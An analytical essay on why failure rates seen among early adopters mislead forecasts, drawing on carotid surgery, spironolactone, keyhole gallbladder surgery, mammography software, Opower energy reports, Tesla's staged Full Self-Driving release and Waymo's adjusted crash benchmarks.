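Medicine has a longer record than AI of what happens after the first users. Doctors usually test a treatment in selected hospitals before others adopt it, and researchers can later count deaths and injuries in insurance claims and hospital records. Failure rates have risen in some cases and fallen in others. An operation on the neck artery killed a larger share of patients outside its trials than in them, and a heart drug seems to have done far more damage in Ontario than in Scotland. Keyhole gallbladder surgery injured a larger share of patients early on than it did later. Software for reading breast X-rays did well in early studies but brought no visible improvement in everyday use.

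### Surgery on the neck artery

In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens the artery that runs up the neck to the brain and removes the fatty deposits narrowing it. The operation is meant to prevent a stroke, but it can also cause one or kill the patient, so it is worth doing only where complications are rare. Of the two North American trials that tested it, NASCET enrolled patients whose narrowed artery had already caused symptoms, and ACAS enrolled patients without symptoms.

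*Selection process for participating surgeons in the Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study* (Moore, Vescera and colleagues, 1991) describes how ACAS chose its surgeons by their results. A surgeon had to do at least 12 carotid endarterectomies a year and submit the last 50 for review. The combined rate of death and neurological damage in those cases could be no higher than 5% overall and 3% among patients without symptoms. Of the 164 surgeons who applied, the trial approved 117, rejected 17 and did not review 30. Fifty cases is too small a sample to screen surgeons reliably. A surgeon whose true complication rate was 6% would have met the 5% limit about four times in ten.

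The trial also excluded some patients, including people aged 80 or over and those with severe diabetes, poor kidney function or cancer, according to NINDS's *Clinical Advisory on Carotid Endarterectomy* (1994), a US government notice to doctors. Surgery cut the five-year risk of stroke or death, as defined in the trial, from 10.6% to 4.8%. According to the notice, this success depended on careful choice of patients and on surgeons with a complication rate below 3%.

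Use of the surgery spread beyond those limits anyway. In seven US states, annual operations rose from 22,300 in 1989 to 51,495 in 1996. After the ACAS notice, surgery rates grew faster among people aged 80 and over, whom the trial had excluded, than among younger people.

Wennberg and colleagues (1998) counted deaths within 30 days of the operation among all 113,300 patients who had it in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared the 86 hospitals that had taken part in the trials with 2,613 others.

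| Patients | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| ACAS trial | 0.1% |
| NASCET trial | 0.6% |
| Medicare, trial hospitals | 1.4% |
| Medicare, other hospitals with the most operations | 1.7% |
| Medicare, other hospitals with a middling number | 1.9% |
| Medicare, other hospitals with the fewest | 2.5% |

Much of the gap in death rates was already present at the trial hospitals. Their Medicare patients died more than twice as often as NASCET's patients, and the death rate at the busiest of the other hospitals was only a fifth higher than that. ACAS's death rate of 0.1% is a poor baseline because it represents about one death among some 800 surgical patients, and the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. The trial hospitals were now treating people the trials would have turned away, and some of the surgeons may not have been in the trials. Death counts by hospital can't separate those two explanations.

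Age probably explains only a small part of the gap. *Safety of Carotid Endarterectomy for Symptomatic Stenosis by Age*, a pooled analysis of 47 studies, found that 1.09% of patients aged 80 and over died around the time of the operation, compared with 0.53% of younger patients. If a fifth of patients are over 80, they raise the average death rate by about a fifth, which is far too little to double it. More of the gap must come from other illnesses and less careful patient selection, or from differences between surgeons.

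Differences between hospitals point more towards skill. After adjustment for other differences, the risk of death at trial hospitals was 43% lower than at the non-trial hospitals that did the fewest operations. It was 15% lower than at the busiest non-trial hospitals, with an uncertainty range from no difference to 31% lower.

The effect of a hospital's experience is less settled than those numbers suggest. Among Medicare patients who had the surgery between 1994 and 1999, adjusted mortality was 1.7% at the hospitals that did the fewest operations and 1.5% at those that did the most. The surgeon's experience seems to have mattered for longer. *Surgeon case volume and 30-day mortality after carotid endarterectomy* (2015) found that patients died more often throughout 2001 to 2008 if their surgeon had done fewer than ten of the operations in the past year. Overall mortality still fell from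 1.40% to 1.17% over those years, even though patients were getting older and sicker and the typical surgeon was doing fewer operations.

In more recent records, the gap has nearly closed. *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients* reports death rates after surgery of 0.1% in patients without symptoms and 0.2% in patients with symptoms, broadly in line with trials. Anyone who treated Wennberg's ratio as a permanent correction for carotid surgery would have overstated the danger to these patients several times over.

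The ratio is also of little use in deciding whether to operate, because a modest rise in the failure rate can matter a great deal when the benefit is small. In ACAS, 2.3% of surgical patients had a stroke or died around the time of the operation, and surgery lowered the five-year risk by 5.8 percentage points. If a less skilled surgeon caused such complications in 5% of patients and the later protection stayed the same, nearly half the benefit would disappear.

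Carotid stenting, a rival procedure that holds the artery open with a mesh tube, showed the same pattern. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* found more strokes and deaths among Medicare patients than many trials had. Operators in those trials had to meet strict standards, and were often supervised by an experienced colleague during their first cases.

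### A heart drug and its blood tests

Spironolactone helps people with heart failure, but it makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. The danger is greater in people whose kidneys work poorly and in those taking ACE inhibitors, standard heart drugs that also raise potassium. A blood test reveals the problem in time to stop the drug or lower the dose.

In 1999 the RALES trial reported that spironolactone cut deaths from severe heart failure by 30%. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* recounts that 14 patients on the drug (2%) developed severely high potassium, compared with 10 (1%) on a placebo, a difference that could have been chance. This seemed reassuring, but RALES had excluded people with poor kidney function or raised potassium, and it tested everyone's blood one, two and three months after they started.

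*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues, 2004) linked the prescription and hospital records of more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario. It examined patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure. Between 1994 and late 2001, spironolactone prescriptions in this group rose from 34 to 149 per 1,000 patients. Hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths linked to it rose from 0.3 to 2.0. In 2001, there were 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital than earlier trends predicted. Readmissions for heart failure and deaths from all causes did not fall significantly.

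The denominator in those rates is all patients in the group, whether or not they took spironolactone. Prescriptions rose 4.4-fold and admissions 4.6-fold, so wider use could explain nearly all the extra admissions even if the risk to each user had stayed the same. Deaths rose faster, almost sevenfold. If some of the 1994 admissions had nothing to do with the drug, the risk per user rose more than the raw numbers show. The Ontario data are strong evidence that the drug did more harm in practice than doctors had expected from RALES, but weaker evidence that people who started after the trial were at greater risk than those who had started before it.

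Doctors in the Tayside region of Scotland thought they were managing spironolactone better than their Canadian colleagues, so they checked linked records for a population of about 400,000 (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, 2010). The number of patients on the drug doubled from 1,018 in the first half of 1999 to 2,067 in the second half of 2001. Admissions for high potassium stayed low, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001. Among heart failure patients on ACE inhibitors, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 patients, while severely high potassium in outpatient tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100.

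It is possible, though not the most likely explanation, that Tayside was too small to show the harm. If a sixth of its people were over 65, Ontario's 560 extra admissions would correspond to about seven a quarter in Tayside, where the total for spironolactone patients of all ages was two. At the low end of Ontario's margin of error, the figure would be nearly four a quarter, and a total of two would not be surprising. Wei and colleagues also did not adjust for other risk factors, and hospitals in the two places may have recorded the diagnosis differently.

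Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Potassium tests among spironolactone patients doubled along with use of the drug, from 5,246 to 10,534 per half-year. Patients averaged about five tests in both periods, so doctors in Tayside kept up a high level of testing after RALES but did not monitor each patient more closely. By 2007 the average was nearly seven, though a scheme that began paying family doctors for such measurements in 2004 may partly explain the later increase.

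The changes in potassium levels fit this explanation. Mildly high potassium became more common in Tayside as use of the drug spread, but severely high potassium did not. Doctors seem to have been catching rising potassium before it became severe. Of the 578 patients who reached a severe level between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug and another 6% had their dose lowered.

Tayside's doctors do not seem to have been unusually strict about who received the drug. Among heart failure patients who developed severely high potassium, 76% had previously had a kidney test result bad enough to exclude them from the RALES trial. If poor selection was common in Scotland as well, then testing probably explains most of the difference in outcomes.

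US hospitals and clinics were weaker on both counts. In *Laboratory monitoring for spironolactone in congestive heart failure* (2006), Shah and Gottlieb reviewed the records of 840 patients who started the drug after RALES. A third had no blood test within three months, and for more than half of them the doctor had not ordered one. Potassium was at least moderately high in 15% of patients and severely high in 6%, three times the rate in RALES. Patients were 70 on average, five years older than in the trial.

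Kidney failure at the outset explains only part of the 15% rate of high potassium. Fifty-one patients had kidney failure, and about half of them developed high potassium, but leaving out all 51 would lower the rate only to around 12%. Risk was also higher in patients whose kidney impairment was well below the trial's cut-off, reaching 35% in those with slightly impaired kidneys. A doctor who had followed the RALES criteria exactly would therefore still have needed the blood tests.

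An earlier, smaller study found worse results. *Complications of inappropriate use of spironolactone in heart failure* (Bozkurt, Agoston and Knowlton, 2003) followed 104 patients and found that cardiologists used the drug more appropriately than primary care doctors did. According to AAFP's summary for family doctors, *Inappropriate Use of Spironolactone in Heart Failure*, fewer than 40% of the patients had proper follow-up and 12% developed severely high potassium.

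Both the patient mix and the level of supervision changed when spironolactone moved from the trial into general use. The contrast between Tayside and elsewhere suggests that supervision can make up for a riskier mix of patients. That is encouraging for anyone releasing a product to less careful users, but the result depended on a cheap test that gives a clear result before the harm occurs.

### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

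In the late 1980s, surgeons began removing gallbladders through small cuts, guided by a camera. The injury they most fear is cutting the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. This injury had become rare in open surgery, occurring in under 0.2% of operations. The review *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* gives a rate of 0.5–1.5% for the new method, based on hospitals' reports from the early 1990s. In one statewide audit, bile duct repairs nearly tripled between 1988 and 1992.

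Surgeons usually went wrong by mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the short side branch they meant to cut. Those accustomed to open operations could no longer feel the tissue, were looking at a flat image, and saw the ducts from below instead of above. Most surgeons had learned the technique on a course lasting one to three days and then practised it unsupervised.

Bile duct injuries clustered in surgeons' early operations. In 1995 the Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, published an analysis of 8,839 keyhole operations by 55 surgeons. The group used a model to estimate that the chance of a bile duct injury fell from 1.7% in a surgeon's first case to 0.17% in the fiftieth. There were only 15 injuries, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain, but about 90% of them happened within a surgeon's first 30 cases.

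A national injury rate therefore depends on the share of operations done by surgeons who are still new to the technique. Suppose every surgeon does 60 operations a year and injures the duct in 1% of their first 30 and 0.2% of the rest. In the year when everybody takes up the technique, the rate is 0.6%. Later, when a quarter of the surgeons are new each year, it is 0.3%, and if no one new joined it would be 0.2%, even with no improvement in the operation itself.

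Real rates of bile duct injury fell. *Bile Duct Injuries Following Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* cites a median of 0.3% for studies after 1995. A forecaster in 1991 who assumed that the pioneers were the best surgeons, and that the rate would rise as ordinary surgeons adopted the procedure, would have been wrong about the direction of change.

Even after this fall, keyhole surgery injured patients more often than open surgery. The same paper found an injury rate of 0.6% in its own patients and suggests that surgeons report fewer injuries than they cause. *Prognostication of Learning Curve on Surgical Management of Vasculobiliary Injuries after Cholecystectomy* still gives rates of 0.5% for keyhole and 0.2% for open operations. It notes that surgeons increasingly operate while the gallbladder is acutely inflamed, which may make injuries more frequent. Practice was lowering the rate while harder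 cases may have been raising it, and neither the averages nor their dates show how much each contributed.

Supervision has changed as well. Surgeons now do their risky early keyhole cases during formal training, with a senior colleague present. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* relies on this when it judges robot-assisted surgery, a newer technique, against the average keyhole injury rate. It covers 4,443 surgeons and lines up their operations by case number rather than date, estimating the injury rate for everyone's first case, then the second, and so on. A developer with usage logs could do the same with sessions. The method needs each person's true first case, and the researchers could assume they had it only because robotic gallbladder surgery was uncommon before their data began in 2010.

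### Software that marks suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection is older pattern-recognition software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for a radiologist to recheck. US regulators approved it in 1998, Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

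Early results justified some enthusiasm. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the radiologist alone found 41 of 49 cancers and the software marked 40. Together they found 19.5% more cancers than the radiologist alone. The share of women called back for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that were discovered only after a scan had been read as normal. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

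Fenton and colleagues (2007) then studied routine practice by comparing American centres that installed the software, before and after they did so, with centres that never installed it. With the software, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and ordered about a fifth more biopsies. They detected 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, though that difference could have been due to chance. Overall accuracy fell. The data ended in 2002, so nobody in the study had used the software for more than a few years, and its defenders could reasonably say the radiologists were still learning.

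Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women using data from 2003 to 2009, a period that makes that defence much harder to sustain. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that radiologists in the study missed 14.7% of cancers with the software and 12.7% without it, and raised false alarms for 8.4% and 8.6% of women without cancer, respectively. Centres that buy software may differ from those that don't, but radiologists who read some scans with the software and some without it also found a smaller share of the cancers when they had it.

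The early benefit probably disappeared partly because of how the early studies were designed. Freer and Ulissey had the radiologist read each scan unaided and then look at the software's marks. With that design, the software could help the radiologist find more cancers but could hardly cause any to be missed, because the radiologist had already committed to a first opinion. In everyday use, a hurried radiologist might give an unmarked scan less attention from the start, a form of automation bias, and miss a cancer that an unaided reading would have caught.

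Cancer is also much rarer in screening, where roughly one woman in 200 has it, than in the 19-radiologist study, where about a quarter of the cases were cancers. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per case, so screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 marks, only a few of which would point to a cancer. Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study dismissed 97.4% of the marks, and someone who dismisses that many may sometimes dismiss one that points to a cancer.

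Outside the studies, the biggest changes seem to have been in how rare cancer was and how radiologists used the software's marks, which makes this mostly a case about patient mix and supervision. The radiologists were not obviously less skilled, and the software was much the same. No study has measured how much patient mix and supervision each contributed.

### Newer AI in Swedish breast screening

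Old detection software is a poor guide to current AI, which has done much better in a large randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

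The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, two read those with a score of 10, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. An interval cancer is one found between screenings, after a scan judged clear. It is the closest screening equivalent of an uncaught failure, although some interval cancers develop after the scan. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

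That is a difference of about 11 cancers between the two groups. The trial was large enough to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than reading by two radiologists, but not that it was better on this measure, as Gommers acknowledges in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, reports clearer results on other measures: screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading for radiologists and no significant rise in false alarms.

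Lund University, which ran the MASAI trial, describes the readers as breast radiologists, a specialism in short supply. Countries with too few of them have the most to gain from cutting the reading by 44%, but they may have to give the AI to general radiologists. MASAI does not show how often general radiologists would overrule a correct AI mark or accept a wrong one, so in this respect it is an early-adopter result, much as ACAS was.

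The product has changed since MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share hardly changed for interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%), so the upgrade helped least with the cancers that readers miss.

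A broader test has begun in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that nearly 700,000 women would take part over three years. With that many participants, researchers could compare results between centres and between more and less experienced readers, if they record who read each scan.

### Why no single multiplier works

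In the medical figures, the error in early failure rates varied too much for a developer to correct for it by multiplying by a single factor.

| Case | What the rate counts | Early or trial figure | Later figure | Later divided by early | What mainly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carotid surgery, 1992–93 | Deaths within 30 days | 0.6% | 1.4–2.5% | 2.3–4.2 | Patients and surgeons |
| Spironolactone, US patients | Severely high potassium | 2% | 6–12% | 3–6 | Patients and blood tests |
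| Spironolactone, Tayside | Severely high potassium | 9.9% | 6.9% | 0.7 | Many more users, with testing kept up |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery | Bile duct injuries | 0.5–1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2–0.6 | Surgeons' practice |
| Detection software | Extra cancers found | About 20% | None | No useful ratio | How readers used it, and how rare cancer was |

Even the rows with a ratio don't measure the same thing. The carotid and US spironolactone rows compare a trial with ordinary care, the Tayside row compares one region before and after wider use, and the gallbladder row compares a profession's first years with its later ones. An average of the ratios wouldn't describe any of these comparisons. It would also depend on which cases were included, and researchers are more likely to investigate a treatment after it has gone wrong.

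The ratios also varied within single cases. Carotid surgery in ordinary hospitals eventually came close to trial results, and the danger of spironolactone depended on whether a doctor in a particular town ordered a blood test. In all the cases, the early rate came from a particular combination of treatment, operator, patient and checks, and people applied it to a different combination as though it depended on the treatment alone.

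In three of the four cases, the risk varied with something a hospital could have recorded from the start: how many operations a surgeon had done, how well a patient's kidneys worked, or how often patients had blood tests. A forecast based on those records would have been more useful than any multiplier, provided the early data included the relevant cases. RALES could not have supplied a rate for patients with failing kidneys, because it excluded them.

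## What happened when energy programmes and automated driving spread

In the medical cases, patients, practitioners and checks often changed together, so researchers could rarely tell how much of a gap came from who adopted first. An American energy-saving programme makes this easier to measure because it sent much the same letter everywhere and tested almost every expansion in a randomised trial.

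### A letter about electricity use

Opower mails households a two-page Home Energy Report on behalf of their electric utilities. The report compares a household's electricity use with that of the 100 nearest homes of similar size and gives tips for using less. At each site (a group of customers that a utility enrolled together), Opower randomly chose which households got the reports and which formed a control group. Only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year, so there was little self-selection by households, but utilities chose whether and when to join.

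In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) collected the results of 111 of these trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households. He tested how well detailed records from the 508,000 households at the first ten sites would have predicted the average saving at the next 101.

| | Average electricity saving in the first year |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
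| Later 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by regression | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

One prediction was too high by 0.41 percentage points, about a third of the saving that the later sites achieved, and the other was too high by 0.66 points, about half of that saving. Allcott calculates that errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings from a nationwide programme by $560–920 million.

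Both predictions had already adjusted for the four household traits that clearly affected savings at the first ten sites: electricity use compared with neighbours, electric heating, having a pool, and floor area. Reweighting barely changed the forecast, and regression made it worse. Early homes with electric heating had saved about one percentage point more than others, and electric heating was more common at the later sites, so the regression predicted that savings would rise, but they fell by a quarter. The forecasts for individual sites were no better, since sites with higher predicted savings did not tend to save more.

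### Why the first sites saved more

Part of the decline happened within utilities. Many started with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and added other customers later. Each new group saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before it at the same utility. About a third of that drop disappears once Allcott accounts for how much electricity the groups used.

Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas also adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded to it more. Average neighbourhood income was about $74,000 at the first ten sites and $59,000 at the later ones. Allcott had data on income, education and hybrid cars for the early households, but none of these clearly predicted who would save more within the first ten sites, so his procedure dropped them from the adjustment. He saw their importance only when he compared utilities with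 each other.

The mix of utility ownership also changed, because utilities with private shareholders mostly waited until the programme had worked elsewhere and states had tightened their conservation rules. Other things being equal, their customers saved almost half a percentage point less than customers of co-operatives and similar non-profits, perhaps because they paid less attention to what the utility sent them.

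Hardly any of the selection among utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 utilities and worked with the first ten that agreed, before anyone knew where the letters would work best. An AI developer could likewise end up with very unusual first customers just by accepting whoever says yes.

Sites that started a year later saved about 0.17 percentage points less. Income, ownership and the other utility traits that Allcott measured explain just under a third of this trend, and he suspects that unmeasured differences between sites also contribute. Savings could also have fallen over time at every site, for instance if households had already replaced their most wasteful light bulbs before the letters came. All the savings are from a site's first year, so time in the programme doesn't explain the trend. But sites that joined later were also measured later, which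 makes it hard to separate differences between sites from changes over time. The letter itself changed little, so it is an unlikely cause.

When sites were added in the order they joined, average savings stayed too high until nearly all 111 were included. Adjusting for utility traits was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. A much smaller random sample of sites would have given better forecasts. Even the full 111 sites were unrepresentative. Applying their average to all 882 large US utilities gives savings of $1.80 billion a year, compared with $1.45 billion after adjusting for the utilities' traits.

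The bias may have begun before Opower's first site. In an earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as at the first ten Opower sites. Hand delivery may have contributed to the larger effects, so the gap is weaker evidence that the choice of households mattered.

### From savings to failures

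Allcott measured a benefit, and the size of the bias he found does not apply to failure rates. If an AI system's success rate drops from 98% to 96%, its successes fall by about 2% but its failures double. Conversely, a programme can lose a quarter of its benefit without harming anyone.

The direction of the selection bias may also differ for AI. Heavy electricity users joined energy programmes first because they had the most to gain. If people adopt an AI system early for the same reason, they may bring unusually hard tasks, and the early failure rate would then be higher than the rate among later users.

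Allcott's trials also had control groups, which most records of AI failures lack. A before-and-after comparison without a control group put the saving at the first ten sites at 2.92%, when the true figure was 1.67%. That error is two to three times as large as the error in predicting savings at the later sites. Allcott found that, for the energy letters, a good experiment was more informative than a poor comparison even when the experiment studied the wrong population. The same may be true when asking whether an AI system causes more mistakes than people make without it.

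The mechanism applies to AI more readily than the numbers do. Suppose five hospitals adopt an AI system early and all of them train their staff well. Records of individual users at those hospitals, however detailed, can't show what happens in a hospital that skips the training. As with Opower's utilities, a trait that all the early adopters share may matter a great deal when later adopters lack it.

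### Tesla's highest-scoring drivers first

Tesla chose the first users of its Full Self-Driving software, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. The company released a test version for city streets to a small early-access group in October 2020, according to Hetzner's *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month* (2021). Carscoops reports that roughly 2,000 people had the early versions, mostly Tesla employees and devoted owners.

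In autumn 2021 Tesla began admitting other owners based on how they drove. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* describes a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the likelihood of a future collision from five measures of driving. Drivers lost points for braking hard, turning aggressively, following too closely, setting off collision warnings, and misusing the older Autopilot system until it switched itself off. Fortune (2021) reported that the first 1,000 or so American owners with a perfect score received the software in October. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that owners with scores of 99 would follow, then 98, and so on.

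Access then widened quickly. In June 2022, Musk announced an expansion to 100,000 cars, InsideEVs reported. The required score eventually fell to 80, according to Johnson, a Tesla investor who writes about the company. Tesla expected most drivers to score at least 80, so that threshold excluded only a minority. Technofication reports that access then opened to the general public.

The first thousand drivers did not necessarily have fewer crashes with the software than later ones. The score mostly measured how people drove by themselves, but safety with the software also depends on how well they supervise it. Of the five measures, only the forced shut-offs tested a driver's attention to an automated system, so a gentle driver could still trust the software too much.

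The score also partly reflected where people drove. Johnson notes that choosing motorway lanes with no car in front helps raise it. High scorers may therefore have used the software on easier roads and supervised it better, and a low crash rate among them would not show which mattered more. Some drivers may also have driven carefully only until they qualified.

### What the crash records leave out

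Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that happen while their more advanced automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) points out that no national rule requires them to report mileage. Without mileage, researchers can still compare types of crash, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless cars, but they cannot calculate how many crashes happen per mile.

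To find out whether Tesla's later drivers crashed more often than its first ones, researchers would need the number of crashes and miles driven for each range of safety scores. They would also need to separate the data by road type and software version, since the software changed as more drivers got access.

Tesla's staged release was well suited to separating the effect of the software from the effect of driver selection. Drivers with safety scores of 99 and 100 were presumably much alike, so while only one of these groups had the software, a difference in their crash rates would mostly reflect the software. Once high and low scorers had the same version, comparing their crash rates on similar roads would show how much driver selection mattered. Outsiders cannot make either comparison from public records.

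The first weeks would in any case have been too short to reveal a higher crash risk. In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 1.6 crashes that set off an airbag per million miles. If each of the first 1,000 Teslas covered 500 miles with the software in a month, they would have an average of 0.8 such crashes at that rate, and a 45% chance of none. If the software doubled the risk, the chance of none would still be 20%.

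The federal regulator NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In October 2025 it also began a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after cars using it had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic, as Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports. The evaluation may establish that the software has a defect without determining how many times per million miles the defect appears, or whether drivers with perfect scores encountered it less often.

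A report that driver-assistance software was engaged during a crash doesn't prove that it caused the crash. In June 2026, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators later said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

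The public evidence doesn't show whether or how Tesla's crash rate per mile changed when the company admitted drivers with lower scores. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which the public record confirms that driver assistance was on, but other details are redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes with similarly redacted records.

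### Waymo's adjusted comparison

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the user's skill hardly matters. Its crash rate is hard to judge mainly because its cars spend more time in busy commercial districts than typical traffic does. Human drivers also crash more in those districts.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, correct for this by dividing each county into small areas averaging 1.27 square kilometres. They calculate the human crash rate in each area from police reports and traffic data, then weight the areas by Waymo's mileage:

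Adjusted human rate = Σ (Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate there) / Waymo's total miles

The result is an estimate of how often human drivers would crash if they spread their driving across the county as Waymo does. In a hypothetical example, people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the adjusted human rate is 5. A Waymo rate of 2.5 would then be 17% below the unadjusted human average but 50% below the adjusted one.

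In the real data, the correction raised the human crash rate by 10–47% in San Francisco and 12–20% in the county that contains Phoenix, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The correction mostly makes Waymo look better, but the reasoning is sound, and the company publishes its crashes and mileage by area so that others can repeat the calculation.

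By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the adjusted human benchmark, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The injury results by city show how much the percentage reduction depends on the benchmark used.

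| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Adjusted human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies between cities by a factor of less than two, but the human rate varies by a factor of more than three. Most of the difference between the 65% and 90% reductions therefore comes from the human drivers. If Waymo expanded to a city where people have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and kept its rate at 0.67, the reduction there would be about two thirds. The overall reduction would fall even though its cars were driving as well as before.

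### Outside checks and open gaps

The study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides a check from outside the company. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person might have called the police about 22% of them. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

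That figure is compatible with Waymo's 82%, which covers injury crashes and includes later miles. Both rely on mileage that Waymo reports itself. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every report will become impractical as fleets grow. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its rule on reporting minor crashes, so a drop in reports after that date would be weak evidence of improved safety.

Waymo's main comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the public traffic data give only yearly averages. Waymo (2026) did adjust for it in a separate analysis of 127 million miles, and found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. 53% of that reduction was between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. If fewer than half of Waymo's miles were in those hours, a later service that mainly carried daytime commuters would prevent fewer crashes per mile.

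The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. That aim is reasonable, but the benchmark sets a lower standard than sober, attentive drivers would. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

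Analysts have also questioned how widely the results apply, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow. The published comparison leaves out motorways. It also combines all software versions, so the results describe an average of past systems, though most of the miles are recent. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

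Adjusting the human benchmark makes the comparison fairer on roads where Waymo already drives, but it doesn't fill these gaps. A forecast for new roads would have to reweight Waymo's own crash rates to match those roads, and Waymo has no crash rate for conditions it has never driven in, such as a snowy motorway.

### With and without a driver

Tesla's customers can use its software on many roads where Waymo doesn't operate, but their crash rate depends on the driver as well as the software. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and a careful driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them, there will be one crash per million miles. A driver who fails to correct five in 1,000 will have five. With no driver and nothing else to prevent a crash, the same software would crash 1,000 times per million miles.

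The crash rate from supervised miles therefore measures how often this software crashes with these drivers watching it, while Waymo's rate covers cars without a driver, on roads the company has chosen, with remote staff available to advise them. Collecting more miles would not make the two rates interchangeable.

Early results from San Francisco support this. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the supervised cars, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The supervised figure combined several companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver at either company. But using it to predict driverless crash rates would have given too high a rate for Waymo and too low a rate for Cruise.

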